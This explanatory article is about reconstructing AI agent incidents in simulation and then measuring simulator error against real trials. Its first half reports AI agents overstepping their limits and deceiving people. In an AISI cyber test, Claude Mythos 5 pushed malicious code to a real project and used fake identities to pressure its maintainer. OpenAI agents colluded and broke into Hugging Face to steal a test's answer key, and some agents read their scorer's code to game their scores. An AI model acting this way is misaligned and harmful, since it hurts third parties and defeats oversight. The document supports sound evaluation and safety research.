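In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. Between July 25 and 28, agents in some of these tests went outside the exercise and acted against real people and organizations on the internet. To reconstruct the incident that summer, investigators in Britain needed a substitute for a person whom one of the agents had tried to harm.

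### A real person outside the exercise

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

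In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed, partly because the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route. It then submitted harmful code to a public software project unrelated to the exercise, and used false identities to press the maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

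During the run, the model referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", meaning characters invented for the exercise. It is unclear whether it would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that, as of August, AISI was not yet sure when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world.

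A live rerun would have exposed the maintainer to the same conduct again, this time deliberately. It would also have started from a different state, because the maintainer had already seen and rejected the code. AISI had also paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened its controls on internet access (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The investigators therefore ran all their follow-up experiments in simulation.

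### Resuming from an edited summary

A long run produces more text than a model can read at once. The software that runs the agent therefore has the model write a summary of its work from time to time, and the agent continues from the summary instead of the full transcript. This is known as compaction. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, used such a summary as a checkpoint:

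1. They took the transcript up to the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the harmful code, and produced a summary with the process used in the original test.
2. They replaced misleading words with neutral ones, such as "personas" with "people".
3. They made up to 16 further edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, as though the model had learned this earlier.
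4. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access answered every tool call, using information from the original transcripts where it could.
5. In separate branches, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise allowed it.

Some edits stated facts, for example that the agent was on the live internet or that the consequences would affect real people. Others removed details that Mythos 5 had cited as signs of an invented character. A few made the plan look less useful by noting that nothing in the exercise depended on the maintainer's project.

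This is much looser than an exact restoration. The simulator made up results even for commands on the agent's own computer, which a snapshot could have restored. The baseline, with none of the 16 edits, isn't a strict factual branch either, because the investigators had already changed the wording in step 2.

AISI's simulator didn't need to be as accurate as the shop's simulated customer, whose reply largely decides the result. AISI only needed to know whether the agent would carry on, not whether the maintainer would have given in. The simulator could get the maintainer's reactions somewhat wrong, as long as its responses didn't change what the agent believed about the maintainer.

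### Sixteen edits and one prohibition

The investigators ran 25 branches with no edits, 25 with two, and so on up to 16. Even with all 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued in all 25 branches, so the true rate of continuing is probably at least 86%. A branch counted as continuing if the model completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action, so some of these branches may not have gone as far as the original run.

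The edits changed the model's answers. With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. With more edits, it said so even more often, but its behavior stayed the same.

The investigators then added a section to the summary explicitly telling the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 branches (12%, plausible range about 3% to 31%). Järviniemi and colleagues find this concerning but point out that such a limit would usually come in the operator's or user's instructions, not in a summary.

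The prohibition stopped the attack in 22 of 25 branches, so Mythos 5 did read the summary and could change course because of it. A general failure to take in the summary therefore can't explain why the model persisted under the 16 edits.

But the edited summary still listed the original plan to submit the code among its next steps, alongside the new reasons not to. The experiment therefore shows what Mythos 5 does when its own notes contain both a plan and facts that count against it, but not whether the model would have made the plan if it had known those facts from the start.

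Other models were inconsistent too. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued in situations where, when asked, they said that continuing would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

Asking about harm directs a model's attention to something it may not consider while working on a task, so the question itself may cause part of the inconsistency. In the branches where models continued, only 11% to 57% of the transcripts, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm. A model that answers a direct question well can recognize the harm, but it may not have considered it before acting.

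### Knowing earlier, or thinking of harm earlier

Anthropic published its own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on October 23, the same day as AISI. Anthropic replayed the transcript many times from different points, without real internet access. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays from early points. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people, the figure fell to 13%.

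By contrast, when replays started in the middle or late part of the attack, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in only 2% of them, and in 5% when the edited transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic hypothesizes that the attack builds up a kind of "momentum". AISI's checkpoint also came after the agent had begun to act against the maintainer, so the findings of the two investigations agree about the later part of the run.

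Together, they suggest that the effect of knowing the maintainer was real would have depended on when the model found out. It might have prevented the attack if the model had found out early, but would probably have made little difference late in the run. The drop from 83% to 13% may exaggerate the chance of prevention, because Anthropic's early edit put a thought about harm into the model's own reasoning. A model that learned only that the maintainer was real would still have had to infer the harm on its own.

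Mythos 5 was bad at drawing that conclusion. When AISI asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often gave reasons that didn't support its answer. The investigators found 15 types of invalid argument in the models' replies, and all of them were arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, in about 12% of its replies, Mythos 5 treated the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial world, although it was released in June of that year.

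Järviniemi and colleagues call this pattern "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they don't know enough about its training to test this. If they are right, a fact about the maintainer could have had much less effect than a ready-made thought about harm. To measure the effect of knowledge alone, an experimenter would have to add the fact at the early point without editing the model's reasoning.

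Anthropic's figures for newer models should be read with more caution. These models began the attack in 0% to 13% of the replays, but they were continuing a transcript that another model had written. OpenAI's deployment simulations had a similar source of error when a new model continued an older model's conversations. In Anthropic's longer replays, a Claude model also simulated the tools. Anthropic relied partly on AI classifiers, whose judgments it could not fully check by hand.

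### One hundred simulated exercises

A single transcript can't show how common such conduct is. AISI therefore built a separate evaluation of 100 varied scenarios and ran eight models on it several times each. Every scenario is a simulated hacking exercise with a stated target and begins with a summary of failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 simulated the whole environment. The investigators measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

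| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task | Under 10% |
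| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

Six of the eight models made at least one attempt, so the behavior in the July incident was not unique to Mythos 5. The exact rates are less certain because they depend on the simulator. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but it held back mainly because of practical obstacles, and the simulator set how hard each step was. An easier simulated world might have raised the rates for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 while leaving those of the other models almost unchanged. Opus 4.8 also reached the limit on how much text it could process in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% rate may be too low.

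### Suspicion from the task and from the environment

AISI is asking how the agent's belief about the maintainer affects it, and the simulator can change that belief. If a simulated response looks artificial, the agent may decide that the maintainer is artificial too, even if the summary was edited to indicate that the maintainer is real. If the agent then carried on, an investigator might conclude that believing the maintainer was real made no difference, when the simulator had persuaded the agent that the maintainer was not real.

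Simulation awareness, a model's stated suspicion or belief that the services or people it deals with are not real, was common in the 100 scenarios. Most models considered whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated in a majority of their runs. But every model except GPT-6 Astra said more often that the services were real than that they were simulated.

This awareness has two sources, which affect a replay differently. The first is the task. A capture-the-flag exercise is artificial by design, so a model has good reason to expect invented people and companies. In the original incident, Mythos 5 described real people it was dealing with on the live internet as personas, a mistake that a simulator could not have caused.

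In other cases, the instructions were the cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. According to the instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

The second source of suspicion is the environment, meaning the responses themselves. In the shop, a stock count that went up after a sale would be an example, while a ticket marked "practice case" would make the agent suspicious because of the task.

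A faithful reconstruction should keep the features of the task that could make an agent suspect an exercise, because the original agent saw them too. Removing them would change the situation investigators want to study. Suspicion caused by the simulator distorts the result because it was absent from the original run.

AISI kept separate counts of statements that services were simulated and statements that tool results were fabricated. The second kind points more directly to the environment, although the investigators could not always tell which one a model meant. They left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because its simulation awareness was too high to trust the results. They kept it in the evaluation of 100 scenarios, where it usually stated that its tool results were fabricated.

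For Mythos 5, the simulator seems to have mattered much less. In the reconstruction of the incident, its reasoning raised the possibility of simulated tool results in only 9% of the runs. The investigators also noticed that, as an attack went on, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. To check whether the simulator had encouraged this, they had another model review the tool results from the 25 runs with all 16 edits. In 18 runs, it judged the results to be evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged them neutral in six runs and evidence for a link in one.

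These checks make it unlikely that poor simulation explains the main result, but neither check is conclusive, because a model's written reasoning may leave out a suspicion that affects its actions, and the review depended on another model's judgment.

In one experiment, AISI asked models to use simulated tools to find out whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 never concluded that the person was real, while the other models did in most of their runs. Everything the models learned from these tools was simulated, so it isn't clear which conclusion the evidence supported. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate investigator might have noticed the simulation and called the maintainer simulated for good reasons.

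An experimenter could separate the two sources by changing one at a time. Making the simulator more or less realistic without changing the task's wording would show how much the environment matters. To measure the task's influence, the experimenter could use the same simulator and vary how clearly the task is presented as an exercise. This second comparison is harder to interpret because a model may also treat an exercise as permitting more than ordinary work does.

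### More misconduct, or less

A test could overstate the risk if the model realizes it is in a simulation. A model that believes a maintainer is a character in a game has less reason to hold back, and it may not act the same way toward people it believes are real. If so, some of the attacks in the 100 scenarios happened only because the scenarios were simulated.

A model that notices the simulation may suspect a test and behave better, so the test could understate the risk. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, which checks whether a model respects its limits, in only 2% of its runs. The newer Anthropic models raised it much more often and attacked much less.

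XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer models did better. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed. AISI replies that the improvement could also come from the models' greater awareness of being tested. Comparing how often models mention a test can't settle this. A model that thinks carefully about whether an action is allowed might both mention the test and refuse to attack, even if mentioning the test didn't cause the refusal. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) makes the related criticism that Anthropic's report on a later model measures how common such awareness is but offers little on how it changes behavior.

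The published rates do allow some bounds. Let a be the share of runs in which a model states that its tool results are fabricated, r₁ its attack rate in those runs, and r₀ its attack rate in all the others. Then

overall rate = a · r₁ + (1 − a) · r₀

For Mythos 5, a is below 0.10 and the overall rate is 0.60, so r₀ must be between about 56% and 67%. The table is therefore strong evidence that this model has a high attack rate, even if every run with such a statement is discarded. For GPT-6 Astra, a is 0.89 and the overall rate is 0.32, so r₀ could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the table provides almost no evidence of how the model acts when it doesn't suspect its tools.

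These bounds are approximate because AISI measured Mythos 5's attacks and its reasoning in different runs of the same scenarios. They also apply only to runs in which a model did not state a suspicion. The same model might act differently in a setting that gave it no cause for suspicion.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such conduct as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Their main argument is that models also mistake real targets for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did in July. A developer therefore can't dismiss an attack just because the model believed its target was simulated. They add that OpenAI found simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal use of a model.

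The investigators also point out that GPT-6 Astra's attacks broke the rules of the task even within the simulation. By the formula above, the model attacked in at least 24% of the runs in which it said its tool results were fabricated. In 99% of the runs in which it attacked, it mentioned possible real-world consequences in its reasoning, so it can't have been entirely sure that nothing was real.

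This argument justifies taking the conduct seriously, but not using its frequency in tests to predict its frequency in ordinary work. If a model attacks in 32% of simulated exercises, mostly while stating that the results are fabricated, the same tendency could cause harm whenever it mistakes a real person for a simulated one. The rate of harm in ordinary work would depend on how often the model makes that mistake, which these scenarios don't measure.

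### When the original agents also recognized a test

Another incident in July 2026 raises the same problem. OpenAI's agents coordinated through unintended channels and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained the answer key to a test. In September, Slocum, Palan and colleagues rebuilt the incident with publicly available models and mocked services (*OpenAI-HuggingFace*, 2026). They divided it into four steps: writing to shared storage without permission, asking other agents for help, sharing ways around the restrictions, and using those workarounds to reach outside systems. They ran each model 64 times on each step.

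The copy differed from the original in three main ways. It was simpler, which may have focused the agents' attention on the few routes available. Scripts replaced the other agents. And the researchers didn't know what the other agents' notes in the shared storage contained, so they invented substitutes for the second step.

These gaps made the second step hard to interpret. Models rarely asked other agents for help, and the rate depended strongly on the invented notes. Adding one sentence to the instructions telling the model it had been trained to collaborate greatly increased the rate. OpenAI's own model had been trained to work with other agents, so the low rates may reflect the substitute models as well as the substitute environment.

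Many of the agents also suspected a test, most often of whether they would invent data when a task was impossible. In the first step, GLM 5.2 expressed concern about fabricating data in 47 of 64 runs. It expressed concern about hacking in only two, and went ahead both times. An agent's belief about what a test measures may therefore discourage one kind of misconduct without discouraging another.

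Slocum and colleagues doubt that this awareness was the main cause of the behavior, and note that OpenAI's agents had also recognized a well-known public test during the real incident. Awareness of a test was therefore part of the original conditions, so its presence in the reproduction doesn't make the reproduction unfaithful. It may still have encouraged the behavior in both settings. If so, the reproduction accurately shows what happened in July but is a poor guide to what the same agents would do in work they believed was real.

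Some of the awareness in the copy clearly came from the environment. In the second step, some agents broke into the software that ran the test and read the code that scored them. They inferred that asking another agent for help would raise their score, even though asking for help was the misconduct the researchers were trying to measure. Slocum and colleagues excluded these runs.

On rare occasions, a newer model, GLM 5.3, left notes warning other agents that parts of the environment seemed simulated. The other agents were scripts, so the warnings had no effect. In a reconstruction with several live agents, one agent that noticed a flaw in the simulator could change the beliefs of all the others, including those that had seen nothing suspicious.

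## Checking substitutes against a few real trials

AISI couldn't check its simulated maintainer against the real one without risking the same harm again. Most of the work that companies give to agents is less dangerous, so an experimenter can let an agent take some actions for real and count how often the substitute gave the right answer. Some actions, such as looking up an order, are safe because they change nothing that matters. For others, the experimenter can get consent, for example from employees who agree to play customers with a real order. Still others have effects that are easy to compensate for, though compensation leaves its own traces.

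The comparisons so far, such as WebHarbor's ranking of models and the success rates with simulated customers, mostly concerned averages. Zhou and colleagues conclude that success with a simulator proves only that an agent can handle that simulator. Roboticists have long studied the difference between simulated and real performance as the "sim-to-real gap", and *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) argues that agent researchers are reinventing methods that robotics already has.

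### Verdict fidelity and false clearance risk

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, ask how often a single pass in simulation holds up. They choose a property that can pass or fail, run the same scenario in the simulator and in reality, and compare the two verdicts:

verdict fidelity = P(simulated verdict = real verdict)

false clearance risk = P(real fail | simulated pass)

Suppose the shop's agent handles 50 real tickets, with the customers' consent, and a simulated copy of each. A run passes if the agent settles the complaint and keeps the sale.

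| | Real pass | Real fail |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated pass | 31 | 8 |
| Simulated fail | 2 | 9 |

The simulated and real verdicts agree on 40 of the 50 tickets, so the verdict fidelity is 80%. Eight of the 39 simulated passes failed in reality, so the false clearance risk is 21%. With so few passes, the true risk could plausibly be from 9% to 36%.

A simulator can match the real pass rate and still give many false clearances. If eight tickets had passed only in reality, instead of two, the rates would have been equal, but there would still have been eight false clearances.

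Chance also causes disagreement. Suppose every ticket has a 50% chance of success, and the simulator reproduces this chance perfectly. A simulated run and an independent real run of the same ticket will still disagree half the time, and half of the simulated passes will fail in reality. To measure how much disagreement is due to chance, the experimenter would have to repeat the real runs as well as the simulated ones. This is easy when the agent is switching on a lamp, but usually impossible when it is dealing with a customer.

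### A lamp that was still on

Zhan and colleagues tested their method in a home with smart lights. A fixed script switched lights on and off 240 times and checked the result at a set time after each command, sometimes only 0.05 seconds later. A camera provided independent evidence. Every trial passed in the simulator, SimuHome, but the results in the real home depended on what was checked.

| Question | Real failures among 240 simulated passes |
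|---|---|
| Did the system report the command as complete by that moment? | 240 |
| Did the software report the right state of the light? | 20 |
| Did the camera see the right state of the light? | 42 |
| Was the light in the right state once it had settled? | 0 |

The 42 failures on camera lasted less than a second and occurred only after commands to switch a light off. All four rows come from the same trials, so a false clearance risk is hard to interpret unless the experimenter also states which property was checked and when. The zero in the last row is still consistent with a true failure rate of about 1.5%.

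Camera evidence counted only in sessions where the difference in brightness between "on" and "off" was large compared with the camera's noise, and changing daylight invalidated some sessions. If evidence was missing or unreliable, the verdict was "abstain". Zhan and colleagues left these trials out of both rates but reported their number, so that readers wouldn't mistake missing evidence for agreement. For example, if 60 of 100 trials have usable evidence and all 60 agree, the verdict fidelity is 100% on those 60 but could be as low as 60% on the full set.

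A second simulator added no independent evidence. It updates only ten times a second, so it gave no result for the 40 of 160 trials with a check after 0.05 seconds. On the other 120, its results matched SimuHome's every time, including on the failures SimuHome missed. Requiring a pass from both simulators lowered the false clearance risk on the camera's test from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because it removed a quarter of the trials.

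When live agents replaced the script, some pairs of simulated and physical trials were no longer comparable. One agent carried out the planned actions in all 32 of its physical trials. Another did so in only 23, took different actions in six and did nothing in three. When an agent acts differently in the simulator than in the physical trial, the verdicts may differ even if the simulator is accurate.

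### From lamps to refunds and customers

Results can differ even from one home to another. In an office and a second home, Zhan and colleagues found no false clearances in the checks of completion, reported state and settled state. The software there changed a device's reported state only after the device had confirmed the command. The cameras couldn't time events within a second, so those checks ended in abstentions. They warn that if any condition of a test changes, its result "must be re-earned".

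Risk estimates from earlier trials had some success in predicting failures within the first home. There was one estimate for each combination of property, direction (on or off) and type of device connection, and all were fixed before being applied to a new combination, in which opening a door switched on a lamp. The verdicts under test came from the home's own software with virtual devices, not from SimuHome. The estimates beat a baseline that ignored the property in all 11 sessions. However, in seven of the eight sessions with controlled lighting, a simple table of each device's past delays did better than the estimates.

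The warning about timing applies to payments too. A provider can accept a refund, and the dashboard can show it as completed, before the customer has the money. An agent that checks too early may report that the customer has been paid when the provider has only accepted the refund. To check the refund as the camera checked the lamp, the shop would need something like the customer's bank statement. The 42 failures in 240 trials can't be used to estimate how often refunds fail. Refunds are also harder to test repeatedly. A lamp settles in seconds and is ready for another trial, but a bank may take days, and its fraud checks may react to the trials.

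People resemble the lamps even less. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) lists human behavior among the things that simulators reproduce badly, because it depends on context and is often irrational. The shop can use Zhan and colleagues' definitions and their rule on missing evidence, but it has to measure its own error rates.

### Correcting a large simulated sample

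Fifty real trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The shop may also have simulated runs on 1,000 other tickets, 80% of which passed. If the 50 tickets with both a real and a simulated run are a random sample of the same kind of ticket, the shop can use them to correct the 80% figure.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few expensive measurements. Write f for a simulated result and Y for a real one, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. With N simulated runs and n pairs, the estimate is

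corrected pass rate = (1/N) Σ f − (1/n) Σ (f − Y)

The first sum covers the large simulated sample and the second covers the pairs. Of the 50 paired tickets, 39 passed in simulation and 33 passed in reality, so simulation overstated the pass rate by 6/50, or 0.12. The corrected pass rate is 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68.

The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

√(s²(f − Y)/n + s²(f)/N) = √(0.1856/50 + 0.16/1,000) ≈ 0.062

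where s² is the variance. The 50 real runs alone give a pass rate of 0.66 with a standard error of 0.067. The 1,000 simulated runs have therefore improved the precision only as much as eight more real trials would have. Without the correction, the simulated 80% has a standard error of just 0.013, so it looks very precise while probably being about 12 points too high.

### Why frequent disagreement limits the gain

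More simulated runs would barely reduce the standard error. Even with a million of them, it would be about 0.061, because nearly all of it comes from estimating the simulator's error with 50 pairs. That estimate is imprecise when the error varies a lot from one ticket to the next.

The simulator's average error matters much less, because the correction subtracts it. In every row of the table below, 39 of the 50 paired tickets pass in simulation and 33 pass in reality, so the average error is always 12 percentage points. The rows differ only in the number of tickets on which simulation and reality disagree.

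| Pairs that disagree | Standard error, full correction | Standard error, weighted correction |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.048 | 0.046 |
| 10 (the shop's case) | 0.062 | 0.057 |
| 20 | 0.089 | 0.067 |

With 20 disagreements, the full correction is less precise than ignoring the simulator. When the simulated sample is much larger than the paired one, the condition for a gain in precision is that the variance of f is less than twice its covariance with Y (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026, *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*). For the shop, the two figures are 0.17 and 0.21, so the condition narrowly holds.

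The last column uses a refinement by Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, which gives the simulator a weight λ according to how well it predicts the real results:

weighted pass rate = real rate in the pairs + λ · (simulated rate in the large sample − simulated rate in the pairs)

λ = Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N) · Var(f))

A weight λ of 0 ignores the simulator, and a weight of 1 applies the full correction. For the shop, λ is about 0.6, and the estimate is 0.66 + 0.6 × (0.80 − 0.78) ≈ 0.67. With 20 disagreements, λ falls almost to zero, so a useless simulator does little harm. But λ is also an estimate, and with very few pairs it can be wrong enough to cancel a small gain.

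An experimenter can use the same formulas before starting to estimate how many real trials are needed, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for this. For a standard error of 0.05, the shop would need about 90 real trials without the simulator, or about 66 with it.

Tests with robots gave gains of a similar size. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues had a robot arm pick up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and simulated the same tasks. When the correlation between simulated and real scores was about 0.6 to 0.7, the simulations replaced 20–25% of the real trials. In another set of tasks, the correlation was close to zero and the simulations didn't replace any real trials.

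Badithela and colleagues also reduced the disagreement due to chance by running 20 simulations for each real trial, with slightly different starting positions, and averaging the scores. The shop could simulate each ticket 20 times and use the share of passes as f, which takes more computing time but no further real trials.

To compare refunds with replacements, the shop needs pairs for both actions, because the simulator may be accurate for one but not the other. With 50 pairs per action and errors like those above, the standard error of the difference is about 0.088. The shop would have a good chance of detecting one action's real advantage only if it were at least around 25 percentage points.

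### Which tickets to try for real

The correction is valid only if the paired tickets are representative, so Badithela and colleagues' method chooses the cases for real trials at random. A cautious shop would prefer to run real trials only on small refunds. Suppose these make up 80% of its tickets and large refunds make up the rest, and the simulator overstates the success rate by 2 points for small refunds and 40 points for large ones. The overall error is then 9.6 points, but a shop that tried only small refunds would subtract only 2.

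The shop can try large refunds less often than small ones if it knows the probability of trying each and gives the rarer trials more weight. Every group must have some chance of being tried, or the shop can't correct for that group's errors.

Engineers also mustn't improve the simulator with the same 50 tickets they use to measure its error, because it would fit those tickets unusually well and the measured error would be too small. Song and colleagues call this reuse double-dipping. The shop can use some of the pairs for improvements and the rest for measurement.

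### What random trials reveal about one past case

A corrected pass rate describes tickets in general. The manager may still want to know whether a particular failure would have been avoided. Nobody can rerun the interaction with that customer, but real trials can narrow the possible answers.

Suppose the shop assigns tickets at random to action A or action B, and A fails 60% of the time and B 20%. If a ticket received A and failed, we can't tell from the trials whether it would also have failed under B. Out of 100 tickets, 60 would fail under A and 20 under B, but we don't know how many would fail under both, because no ticket receives both actions.

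- If all 20 tickets that fail under B also fail under A, then B would have saved 40 of A's 60 failures, or 67%.
- If none of the 20 fail under A, then B would have saved all 60, or 100%.

The chance that B would have avoided the failure is therefore between 67% and 100%. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove that no narrower range follows from the two failure rates alone. With p for A's failure rate and q for B's, the range is

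max(0, p − q)/p ≤ P(B would have succeeded | A failed) ≤ min(p, 1 − q)/p

If B never causes a failure that A would have avoided, the answer is exactly 67%. This extra assumption (monotonicity) is doubtful for the shop, since a customer who would have been happy with a refund may be annoyed to be offered a replacement.

The range is also valid only if the past ticket comes from the same population as the trials and conditions haven't changed since. One ticket's result must not affect another's, so the range doesn't apply when two customers compete for the last grinder. The failure rates must also be accurate. With 100 trials per action, chance alone could put the lower limit anywhere from about 49% to 78%.

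Finally, the choice of A for the past ticket must have been unrelated to how the ticket would turn out (exogeneity). A ticket from the trial meets this condition because chance picked its action. In ordinary work, an agent may choose A because a customer seems difficult. Tian and Pearl show that the trials alone then provide no limits, but can be informative when combined with records of free choices.

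In their invented example, 1.6% of patients in a randomized trial die with a drug and 1.4% die without it, so the drug seems almost harmless. Outside the trial, 1,000 of 2,000 patients choose to take it. Two of them die, and so do 28 of the 1,000 who don't take it. At the trial's 1.4% death rate, 28 of the 2,000 would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The patients who didn't take it account for all 28 of those deaths, so both users who died would have survived without it. Applying the first formula to the trial's death rates would have given a lower limit of only 12.5%.

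More information about the ticket can change the range considerably. Suppose half of the shop's customers need a grinder urgently. For them, A fails 90% of the time and B 10%, while for the others both fail 30% of the time. The overall rates are still 60% and 20%. The chance that B would have avoided the failure is between 89% and 100% for an urgent ticket, and between 0% and 100% for any other. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops ways to narrow such ranges using partial knowledge of the causes.

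### Actions that nobody may try

An investigator is not allowed to empty a customer's account or send malicious code to a stranger's project as a test. The actions with the gravest consequences therefore get no real trials, even though a false clearance does the most damage for those actions. If 10% of the shop's cases are off limits and the corrected pass rate for the rest is 68%, the overall rate could be from 61% to 71%. This range is fairly narrow, but it is of limited use because one failure among the untried cases may matter more than all the other failures combined.

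Rare failures are hard to detect even where trials are possible. An agent that doesn't fail in 50 trials could still have a failure rate of about 6%. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the shop would need about 3,000 trials without a failure.

One response is to try a harmless action that works the same way. Zhan and colleagues were concerned about heaters on smart plugs but tested lights, because leaving a light on for half a second is harmless. This is a reasonable way to look for faults in the software that both devices share. It can't reveal faults specific to heaters, and somebody has to argue, without a trial, that the shared software is what matters. Likewise, a one-dollar refund can reveal that the agent sends the wrong currency code, but not that the provider holds large refunds for review.

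A provider's test mode is another common substitute. In the sandboxes described in Stripe's *Testing use cases*, developers use test card numbers, and no money reaches a real bank. Coinbase says its sandbox also runs no compliance checks. A sandbox can show whether a request has the right format and how the agent handles a prepared error, but it leaves out the decisions of banks, fraud teams and customers, which often determine whether a large payment goes through. Stripe also warns that one test can affect later tests with the same card.

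Stripe's terms prohibit testing in live mode with real payment details, so the shop can't always test by making real payments and refunding them afterwards. It can instead collect real results from refunds that it owes customers anyway.

The shop can let the agent write an email and block it before delivery. The draft shows the recipient, the wording and the agent's decision to send it, but not whether the email would have reached the inbox, how the recipient would have answered or what the agent would have done next. An agent that knows a person will review its drafts may take more care than usual, or write things it wouldn't have sent without review.

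Test modes and drafts are most useful for measuring how often an agent attempts a harmful action, as opposed to how often the attempt succeeds:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(harm | attempt)

If the agent drafts a wrongful transfer in 2 of 1,000 cases, the shop can assume every attempt would succeed and estimate the risk at no more than 0.2%, without knowing how a bank or a victim would respond. This estimate holds only if the agent attempts such transfers as often in real work as in the test, and an agent that recognizes a test card or a sandbox address may behave differently.
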